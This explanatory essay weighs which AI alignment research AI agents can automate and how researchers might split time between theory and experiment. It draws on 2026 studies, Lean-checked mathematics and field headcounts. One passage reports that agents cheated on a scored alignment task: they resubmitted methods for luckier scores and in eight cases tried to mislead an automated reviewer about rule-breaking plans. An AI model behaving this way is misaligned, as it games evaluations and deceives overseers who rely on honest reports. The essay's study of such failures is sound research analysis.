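Sharing nothing avoids most of that risk, but it also gives up outside criticism and any work others would have built on the result. One participant in the 2023 discussion favoured sharing within trusted clusters. When asked how this would work beyond a single organisation and whether anyone had tried it, he said he mostly meant keeping results within one research group, and had no better answer for people who work alone.

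## Which kinds of research AI systems can take over

AI systems now do some research. If they can soon do one kind of work cheaply, people may do better to spend their time on another. The dispute over theory and experiment therefore depends partly on which kind AI systems take over first.

### Research that people can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in a 2025 essay that AI systems will take over research most easily where people can check the results. Developers can train a system on the outcome of a check, or keep adjusting how they use the system until its work passes. Without a check, they may get research that only looks good or that flatters the reader's views.

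He sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In the first, they check whether a number, such as a language model's loss, improves. In the second, which he calls normal science, they ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed, but can run more experiments to answer them. The third is conceptual research, where neither experiments nor formal methods help much. People can only think and argue about a claim, as they do in philosophy, and they often still disagree afterward.

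Carlsmith calls research "conceptual" if its results are hard to check, whatever kind of thinking produced them. He doesn't count relativity as conceptual research, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is normal science, so he is fairly optimistic about automating it. He worries more about work such as clarifying what agency is, or judging whether an overall safety plan is sound. But he thinks automated experiments could help with this work too, by testing ways to supervise AI research and by showing how systems trained on checkable questions behave on uncheckable ones. He is cautiously optimistic that this approach could produce AI systems as good at alignment research as the best human experts, without requiring a conceptual breakthrough that experiments can't test.

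### Knowing what an experiment measures

In the discussion of the essay, a reader objected that ordinary experiments already depend on conceptual judgement. The reader had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb the chemicals they use as signals, and found two figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Anyone who repeated the two experiments would get the same two numbers, and might conclude that the answer depends on the method. The reader thought that one experiment had instead measured how fast the chemical leaves the gap between cells. Repeating the experiments would not suggest this explanation, so a researcher would have to think of it.

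Carlsmith replied that once somebody proposes this explanation, an experiment can probably test it, so people could check an AI system that proposed it. The reader answered that people can only check the suggestions a system makes. A person can examine a flaw that the system points out in a study, but has nothing to examine when the system reports that nothing is missing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all studies contain a hidden flaw, and that an AI reviewer finds a share $d$ of these flaws and never raises a false alarm. If the reviewer finds nothing wrong with a study, the chance that it is flawed anyway is

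$$\frac{0.5(1-d)}{0.5(1-d) + 0.5} = \frac{1-d}{2-d}$$

This is 9% if the reviewer catches nine flaws in ten, but 44% if it catches only two in ten, which is hardly better than no review. People could estimate $d$ by hiding flaws in studies and counting how many the reviewer finds, though planted flaws may again be easier to find than natural ones.

### Experiments with a score

Two experiments from 2026 show how much depends on how the work is checked. In the first, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents tried to make small open models less prone to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, agreeing with users' mistakes and complying with disguised harmful requests. Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training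 method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw its score and tried again, sharing their results as they went.

Each failure had three to five tests. For each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score was closed by the training. The agents' score was the geometric mean of these shares, so an agent couldn't score well by mastering only one test. With two tests, closing half of each gap scores 0.5, while closing 90% of one and 10% of the other scores only $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.3$. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

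For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the originals in almost every comparison.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on proposals for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For three of these failures, no human proposal both raised the score and left the model's other abilities intact. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help. An agent cost about \$4 an hour to run, not counting the computation for training, compared with \$150 for a researcher.

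This comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had one attempt and couldn't revise it after seeing a result. The agents' best method was also the best of about 150, and scores vary by chance. If all 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. With four methods, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, the highest would be about 1.0 above it. The agents' methods worked on the unseen tests, but those tests don't show what the researchers would have found with 150 attempts.

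People also chose the tests, which mattered because when the agents worked with only one test, their improvements didn't carry over to others. Deciding which tests capture deception is the sort of judgement the reader had in mind. Chen and colleagues therefore propose that people build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

Chen and colleagues found 39 cases of cheating by agents among 1,601 methods (2.4%). This count includes only the cheating that another AI system caught. In most cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. None of these methods was among the reported results.

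An early trial came closer to how companies might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. That version scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. So a weaker system can help align a somewhat stronger one, at least where people already have a test for the failure.

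### Experiments without a score

Opus 4.8 did much worse on open questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers that the agents hadn't seen. One question was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model learned from. Each agent had six days, \$3,000 of credit for running the model and a budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results.

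The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven colleagues Kirgis et al. had asked beforehand expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents' early hypotheses also resembled those of the original authors, but those authors gave the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

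The agents failed mostly in judgement. They tried promising ideas on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up, dropped the ideas when they failed these weak tests, and presented the failures as findings. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Viet Nguyen, who graded the other paper, objected that it concluded from a few unsuccessful signals that no useful signal existed.

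AI reviewers pointed out to the agents many of the faults that human experts later found, though they mixed serious faults with trivial ones. The agents needed to redesign the experiments, but instead they added caveats and narrowed their claims. Because both papers were poor, a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive, so the reviews don't show whether AI systems can tell poor research from good. If they can, they may be better at recognising poor research than at not producing it, and developers could train them on such reviews.

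This is early evidence, since it comes from only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Rerunning one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so they weren't specific to one model, though newer models may do better.

Both experiments involved empirical work, and the second was normal science by Carlsmith's account, the kind of research he hoped machines could take over fairly soon. The results suggest that the work becomes hard for agents earlier than he thought, as soon as they have to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. The reader's objection therefore looks stronger than it did in 2025. Agents can already do many of the tasks in an experiment, but people still have to decide what it should measure.

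### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has the best check because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language made for the purpose. Suppose a system solves 10 of 100 problems, writes convincing but wrong proofs for 18 and gives up on the rest. A reader who can't tell the difference has 28 proofs, of which only 36% are right. Lean rejects the 18 wrong ones, so even a system that usually fails can produce reliable results.

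In February 2026, OpenAI attempted ten research problems that mathematicians had set as a challenge. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, after hearing from experts, OpenAI thought that at least five attempts were probably correct, but one that it had been confident about was wrong. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that the ten results OpenAI announced in August all came with Lean proofs.

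On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results, produced by an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the groups, or about 156, had a complete Lean proof, which leaves about 216 for people to check. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one had spread to two others, and it revised 14 more. Reports disagree about whether OpenAI or outside experts found the error.

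Independent review has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that seven seemed relevant to him and that only one had a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that by late November experts had found errors that invalidated the conclusions of further manuscripts, which had since been corrected. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but some to contain possibly serious errors. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model had failed to solve, so that people could judge the successes fairly.

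The low number of withdrawals is weak evidence that the results are correct, since experts have read only a small part of the collection. An error in one result may again spread to others. For example, Leech and colleagues describe a proof about which equations have solutions in fractions. It relies on two other new, unconfirmed results from the same release.

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but people must confirm that this statement matches the problem they care about. That is easy for one of the October results, which rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in part of the region where they might lie. The statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check. Confirming that a statement matches the problem is harder when the problem needs many new definitions.

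The code and the written paper can also differ. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge examined OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and found that the Lean proof didn't match the one in the paper. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, but readers of the paper would be studying a different argument. Lean also doesn't check whether a proof credits earlier work. Experts told Scientific American that two of the August results used other people's recent ideas without citing them properly.

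A proof can also pass every check without adding much to people's understanding. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. In November, five physicists OpenAI had asked to assess the proof confirmed that the Lean code, about a million lines long, matched the problem. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicists did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

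One of the October manuscripts proved a case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry. The proof has simplified the number theorist Dongryul Kim's work, but he doubts that anyone understands it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. The same article says that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, found with Claude's help, and that researchers have since verified it. This would be the most remarkable of the results, but the article is a second-hand account and therefore weak evidence for it.

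### Work that only argument can check

None of these studies tests whether AI systems can do conceptual work. In 2025, Carlsmith found AI systems useful for thinking through conceptual questions and thought them better at philosophy than most bright undergraduates, but this is one person's impression. The closest evidence is that the agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues struggled to interpret their evidence. Those agents were doing empirical research, though, so the result may not apply to conceptual work.

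Researchers could adapt the same method to conceptual work. They could give an agent an unpublished theorem about AI systems and ask which of its assumptions real systems break, as Turner's critics did with his theorem about power. Experts who had already found the weak assumption would then judge the answer. Their verdict would be more reliable than a general opinion of the agent's philosophy, although they might wrongly dismiss a real weakness that they had missed.

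*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains why poor conceptual work could be especially dangerous. It considers automating alignment research with honest AI systems that do not sabotage the work but make errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers who lack a solution usually know it, but if the research looks convincing and its errors stay hidden, they may build the next system in the belief that it is safe.

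### What people should do in the meantime

One could conclude that people should leave experiments to machines and do theory now. Agents can already run scored experiments for a few dollars an hour, and they will probably get better at unscored ones. Conceptual work might then still be missing when dangerous systems arrive, especially if, as Soares argues, its steps have to be done one after another.

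Theory includes proofs, and AI systems may take those over sooner than untidy experiments. A person who spends the next few years proving theorems about idealised agents could be as replaceable as an experimenter. Deciding which theorem is worth proving is harder to automate. For example, Lean would not have caught the flaw in the first version of ARC's sampling conjecture, because the flaw was in the statement itself. People also learn some of this judgement by running experiments, so a theorist who leaves all experiments to AI systems may lose it.

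The opposite conclusion is that people should leave both experiments and proofs to machines and work on checking the results. Once people can check a kind of research, machines can do a lot of it, so an hour spent on a good test may be more useful than an hour spent on a method. Carlsmith's plan is close to this, because he wants automated experiments to improve how people evaluate AI research. The study by Chen and colleagues is a small example of how this could work.

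A capable search will also find the faults in a check, as optimising against a reward model does, so the checks would need constant repair. Somebody also has to decide what to check. Chen and colleagues list unknown failures first among the ways their approach could go wrong, because agents can't improve a score that doesn't exist. They suggest training a model to predict which failures the next generation of systems will have. Until something like that works, people will have to identify new failures through theory or find them by accident in experiments, as Betley and colleagues did with emergent misalignment.

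Checking seems the better choice of the two because it stays useful whichever kind of research machines learn to do next. It is also partly conceptual, so people who choose it will still do some theory.

With either choice, there is still a danger that capability research is easier to automate than alignment research. Another reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that revenue eventually shows whether a system is capable, and that developers can recover from a failed attempt to improve one, whereas alignment depends on fallible human judgement and might allow no second attempt. Carlsmith agreed that this was very possible, which is one reason he also wants limits on how fast companies develop capability.

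Simon and colleagues argued that human experts will stay involved for some time, in reply to people who expect AI systems to understand themselves before humans do. Mathematical results from 2026 support this view for now, since people still had to choose many of the problems, check that the code matched the questions, and work out what the proofs meant. But the results also show that machines can produce correct mathematics faster than people can understand it, so the human role may soon be mostly to understand what machines have already produced.

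Another reason to keep people involved in research on AI itself is that developers can't accept a theory for deciding whether to trust AI systems just because an AI system finds it convincing. A formal proof partly avoids this problem, because Lean checks it the same way whoever wrote it. People would still have to judge whether the proof uses the right definition of a trustworthy system.

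## How to divide time between theory and experiment

People still have to decide how to spend their research time, however much of the work machines take over. A researcher has to decide what to do this month, while a funder has to decide how many people should do each kind of work. Advice that is good for each researcher can still divide the field's effort badly, because everyone may sensibly give up on the same hard problem and leave nobody working on it.

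### A forty-hour week

The best division depends on how theory and experiment combine. Suppose a researcher has 40 hours a week and spends $T$ of them on theory and $E$ on experiments. At first, an hour of experiments is as productive as an hour of theory ($a = 1$). Then better tools make experiments four times as productive ($a = 4$).

| How the hours combine | Output | Best week at first | Best week with better tools |
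|---|---|---|---|
| They multiply | $T \times aE$ | 20 theory, 20 experiment | 20 theory, 20 experiment |
| The scarcer one sets the limit | $\min(T, aE)$ | 20 theory, 20 experiment | 32 theory, 8 experiment |
| They add | $T + aE$ | Any split | 0 theory, 40 experiment |
| They add, with diminishing returns | $\sqrt{T} + \sqrt{aE}$ | 20 theory, 20 experiment | 8 theory, 32 experiment |

If a researcher's output is proportional to hours of theory multiplied by hours of experiment, the researcher needs both, because with no hours of either, there is no output. Better tools then make every division of the week four times as productive, so the best division stays the same.

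Now suppose each experiment needs a fixed amount of thought to design and interpret. With the better tools, 20 hours of experiments would require 80 hours of thought. If the researcher cuts experiments to 8 hours and thinks for 32, output rises from 20 to 32. In this case, making experiments more productive is a reason to spend less time on them.

People usually run their best experiments first and learn less from later ones, so the researcher should spend most of the week on experiments but keep 8 hours for theory. Doing only the more productive of the two would make sense if each hour were worth as much as the last, but that is rarely plausible for a whole week.

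Experiments are taking less work now that AI agents can run some of them. Two people can agree on this and still draw opposite conclusions about what to do, because they disagree about whether theory and experiment can replace each other.

A single result sometimes needs only one kind of work. Researchers proved the theorem on logical induction without experiments and discovered emergent misalignment without a theorem. Longer projects seem to depend on both. ARC used error analysis to find which corrections its estimator needed, then ran experiments to confirm the analysis. A project often needs more theory when it has accumulated many unexplained results, and more experiments when it has many untested conjectures.

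A researcher needs to do both theory and experiment only when working alone. Two specialists, one in each, can put in the same total hours and probably do better work, but only if they work on the same problem and talk to each other.

### What to do first

A researcher who has decided to do both theory and experiment still has to choose an order. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, used to start with the easy parts of a project. He often then found a fundamental obstacle in the hard part and had to throw the easy work away. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, he recommends starting with the part that gives the most information per unit of time, which means the part that could end the project soonest.

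Suppose a project needs an experiment that takes one day and succeeds 70% of the time, and a proof that takes ten days and succeeds half the time. If either fails, the researcher drops the project. The average time spent is

$$1 + 0.7 \times 10 = 8 \text{ days} \qquad \text{or} \qquad 10 + 0.5 \times 1 = 10.5 \text{ days}$$

with the experiment first or the proof first. The chance that both succeed is 35% in either order (if they are independent), so the researcher completes a project about every 23 days instead of every 30.

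The hardest task shouldn't always come first, because it may also be slow. What matters is the chance of failure per day,

$$\frac{1 - p}{t}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success and $t$ is the time the task takes. This is 0.3 for the experiment and 0.05 for the proof. Steinhardt thought that comparing orders by the time they save would be impractical for many tasks, since the number of possible orders grows so fast. In fact, if the tasks are independent and each one fails only at the end, sorting them by this ratio always gives the best order. Swapping any two neighbours that are out of order saves time, so one can simply keep swapping.

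Tasks often fail partway through, however. If a task is equally likely to fail in every minute it continues, the right quantity to sort by is the failure rate

$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln p}{t}$$

In one of Steinhardt's examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, while a hard one takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. If failures appear only at the end, doing the easy task first takes 246 minutes on average, and doing the hard one first takes 252. If failures can appear at any moment, starting with the hard task is slightly better. He admits that people can't estimate such probabilities well, so differences this small don't matter. The rule is useful when the rates are far apart, as they often are for a quick experiment and a long proof.

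Testing a task before doing it can save more time than changing the order. Before attempting the ten-day proof, the researcher could spend a day simulating the system or looking for counterexamples. Suppose the proof fails only when the conjecture is false, and that this search exposes four in five of the false conjectures. It then stops 40% of projects for a day's work, so it should come before even the experiment, and the average falls to

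$$1 + 0.6 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.7 \times 10 = 5.8 \text{ days}$$

Steinhardt similarly advises experimenters to download a few thousand examples and read some of them before spending weeks on a large dataset. If one part of a system is hard to build, he suggests temporarily replacing it with a version that uses information the real one wouldn't have, such as the correct answers, to see whether the rest of the system works even with that help.

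Steinhardt also warns against concluding too much from a failure. If an idea has three steps and there are ten ways to do each, there are 1,000 versions of it, and one failed experiment rules out only 0.1% of them. A researcher who finds out why it failed may rule out hundreds at once. Steinhardt once spent months on different approaches to a problem before noticing that they all failed for the same reason, though he'd had the data to see this within a couple of weeks.

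The evidence that this works is mostly his own experience. He went from more than a year of little progress to about one project every four months, though he made other changes too. He estimates that ordering tasks well makes research two to three times as efficient. In the example above, it helps by a factor of only 1.3, so a twofold or threefold gain would need projects with more steps or more uneven risks.

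The rule also doesn't help researchers judge whether a project is worth finishing. Turner proved his theorems about power-seeking, but later decided they were about the wrong thing. The easiest way to test such a project is to ask whether real systems will meet the theorem's assumptions. This takes no computing power and perhaps an afternoon, but the researcher has to be willing to accept the answer, and Turner at first wasn't.

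### What working researchers advise

Simon and colleagues strongly support developing a mathematical theory of deep learning, but they still advise newcomers to run experiments often. Experiments in this field are quick and need few resources, and theorists can use them to check assumptions, see where a theory breaks down, and find new things to explain. They suggest including a simple experiment in every paper. They also advise trying a few different problems before going deep into one, as most of them did.

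This advice suits people who study small networks. It is harder to follow for people who study what a superintelligent system would do, or who need a model that only a large company can afford to train. They can still test parts of an argument on small cases, as ARC does with its tiny networks.

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, thinks beginners often get stuck because they try to test hypotheses too early. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, he describes an earlier stage of exploration, when researchers don't yet know the right questions. They might start out only wanting to know what changes inside a language model when developers train it to chat. Nanda recommends running quick experiments, plotting data and following one's curiosity. Much of this work is conceptual, since it aims to find a good question, but researchers do it by looking at data.

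Once there is a hypothesis, Nanda is much stricter. He warns in *My Research Process* that many research insights are false by default. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he recommends tying research to a task with an objective measure of success, because it is very easy for researchers to fool themselves. An insight can also be true but useless, so he wants tasks that stand in for something that matters, such as stopping future models from thinking they are being tested. A theorist could similarly decide in advance what a new concept should allow people to predict or do.

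Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, has sketched how researchers could alternate between theory and experiment. They would examine networks that show behaviour relevant to alignment, build tools to see what happens inside them, and gradually assemble a theory from the quantities that turn out to matter, roughly as people went from steam engines to temperature and then to thermodynamics. They would still need theory at the start to decide which behaviour is relevant. Filan also lists cases where theory helped before there was much data, including deceptive alignment and the ways training on human feedback can fail. He had thought about the post for less than an hour, but it gives theorists specific work to do while experimenters gather data.

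Theorists can also lose touch with the rest of the field. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment, thinks such work is neglected and possibly crucial, but he worries about theorists who dismiss other research. If theory succeeds, he expects it to do so by engaging with ordinary work on existing systems, and he fears that contempt for that work will make theory harder to support. Adam Shai, who works on the theory of what networks represent, added that people who disagree with the mainstream should show that their ideas work in a concrete experiment or model. Doing so persuades others and protects theorists from fooling themselves with beautiful ideas.

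### How many people do each kind of work

Very few people in AI safety work mainly on theory. Stephen McAleese, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimated that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, twice as many as in 2022. Another 500 worked on policy and other non-technical subjects. Adding up his list of organisations gives this division of the technical work:

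| Kind of work | Full-time equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous, mostly empirical | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluating models | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of language models | 82 | 14% |
| Other, including security and control | 98 | 16% |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 1.3% |
| ARC's theoretical research | 4 | 0.7% |

Agent foundations and ARC together have 12 people, or 2%. MIRI would have added ten more, but McAleese lists its research team as closed in 2024.

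These numbers are rough, because McAleese made an intuitive guess for each organisation after looking at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. One commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team was larger than the 30 he listed, and another suspected that he had missed a third to a half of the people in the field. He also listed Timaeus and Simplex, two small groups that rely heavily on mathematics, under interpretability. Counting their ten people as theorists would raise the share of theory to 3.6%. His count also leaves out most university researchers who study the theory of deep learning without a focus on safety.

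Counting other missing people would lower the theorists' share. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 people at AI companies work "in some sense" on adjusting the behaviour of existing models. If McAleese counted none of them, adding them all would make the 12 theorists about 1% of the total. But Arb Research acknowledges that it mostly finds work on problems that people can already write papers about, so it may miss a theorist who spends a year thinking and publishes nothing.

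There seems to be no reliable breakdown of spending between theory and experiment. Theory's share of spending is probably smaller than its share of people, since experimenters also need computing power.

In the discussion of *PSA*, Christiano wrote that machine learning researchers, policymakers and the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, all predictably undervalue foundational work and methods that would work at any level of ability. He still thinks incremental work helps. As ARC's founder, he has an interest in promoting foundational work, but when he defends incremental work he is supporting people who compete with ARC for funding and staff.

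His two claims fit together because funders are deciding where the next person should go, not which kind of work is better overall. Suppose the value of each kind of research grows as the square root of the number of people doing it. One more person then adds an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 12 people in theory and 592 elsewhere, the next person adds more to theory unless the other work is at least

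$$\sqrt{\frac{592}{12}} \approx 7$$

times as valuable for the same number of people. If there are really 22 theorists, the figure is about 5. Someone can therefore think that experiments are several times as valuable as theory and still want to hire another theorist. The calculation assumes that the next theorist would be about as good as the present ones and would have something useful to do, which is what people who are sceptical of theory doubt.

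### Why people leave hard problems

A field can become too concentrated on some problems even if nobody intends it. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth argues that most alignment researchers work on problems because they are easy, like a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. He thinks this is largely due to the process that selects researchers.

Wentworth imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when somebody has tampered with the sensors that people rely on. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge the answer. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to another subject. Bob has modest results to show, so he stays and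 funders keep paying him. He has clearly made progress on something, but it is very hard to measure whether that progress makes anyone safer.

This kind of selection can be powerful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people join a field every year and half of them choose hard problems. Each year, 20% of the people on hard problems stay, compared with 80% of those on easy ones. The numbers eventually settle at

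$$\frac{50}{1 - 0.2} \approx 63 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{50}{1 - 0.8} = 250$$

so four fifths of the field works on easy problems, although newcomers are evenly divided.

Alice did what Steinhardt recommends, and it was probably the right choice for her. But when everyone in her position does the same, few people work on the hard problem, and newcomers keep repeating the same first few months of work. Funders could reduce this waste by offering longer grants for problems they consider essential and by crediting researchers who explain clearly why an approach fails. Steinhardt thinks failed attempts are worth publishing only if they come with such an explanation, and Alice has one.

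The argument shows only that a problem's popularity is poor evidence of its importance. The easy problems may still be the right ones, since the same selection would occur in a field where people should work on them. Wentworth concedes this, and assumes from the start that most researchers are looking in the wrong place. Medical researchers have often made progress by working on what they could measure.

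Wentworth also thinks that when newcomers see no way to approach a hard problem, they flinch within seconds and then find a reason to work on something easier. This surely happens sometimes. But two of the excuses he lists, the hope that partial progress will help and the plan to have near-term AI systems solve the rest, are also serious positions that Christiano and Carlsmith defend with arguments, and a theory about people's motives can't refute them.

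He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical ability of a physics PhD graduate, since he has seen such people find ways into the hard problems. He says they needn't all be theorists. He would also like them to form a community mostly separate from the present field, so that they reward one another for progress on those problems. Gietelink Oldenziel, who organised the conference that Wentworth holds up as a model, worries about this sort of separation. It would protect people from the pull of easy results, but MIRI's experience with secrecy suggests that it would also delay outside criticism. The group could hold its own conferences and still ask its critics to review the work.

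### When to differ from the average

Even if someone knew the best division of time for the whole field, few researchers should divide their own time that way. If a tenth of the field's time should go to theory, it is usually better for one researcher in ten to work on it full-time than for everyone to spend a tenth of their time on it.

Who should work on theory depends partly on ability. Wentworth's standard is high, while Simon and colleagues ask for a firm grasp of undergraduate mathematics, some familiarity with deep learning and a desire to learn. These standards are for different problems, so someone who makes no progress on the foundations of agency may still do well at modelling how small networks train. Since people often misjudge what they are good at, trying a few short projects of each kind is a better guide than a preference formed by reading.

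The speed of feedback matters too. Training a small network may take minutes, so a beginner can make and correct hundreds of mistakes in a few months, whereas a mistake in conceptual work may go unnoticed for years. Nanda wrote *How I Think About My Research Process* for interpretability researchers. He thinks its advice should also suit other empirical sciences with short feedback loops, but he is less sure about other fields. A newcomer who wants to do conceptual work could therefore begin with experiments to learn how often plausible ideas turn out to be wrong. Anyone who starts with conceptual work instead needs critics who will read drafts every few weeks.

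The choice also depends on how much time is available. Suppose a programme of theory would take ten years and a set of experiments two, and that they are equally likely to succeed. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance of having two years before dangerous systems arrive, but only a 30% chance of having ten, should choose the theory only if its success would be worth at least three times as much. A doctoral student with four years of funding has a similar but more ordinary problem, and may do better to look for a part of the theory that would be useful by itself.

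A field can start theory and experiments at the same time, which one person can't do. Suppose two years of experiments would show whether a ten-year theory programme is worth pursuing, and dangerous systems are eleven years away. A lone researcher who follows Steinhardt's rule will run the experiments first and finish the theory a year too late. A funder can pay one group to run the experiments and another to begin the theory immediately, accepting that two years of the theorists' work may be useless. That risk is easier to justify when each step of the theory depends on the one before, because hiring more theorists later wouldn't make up for a late start.
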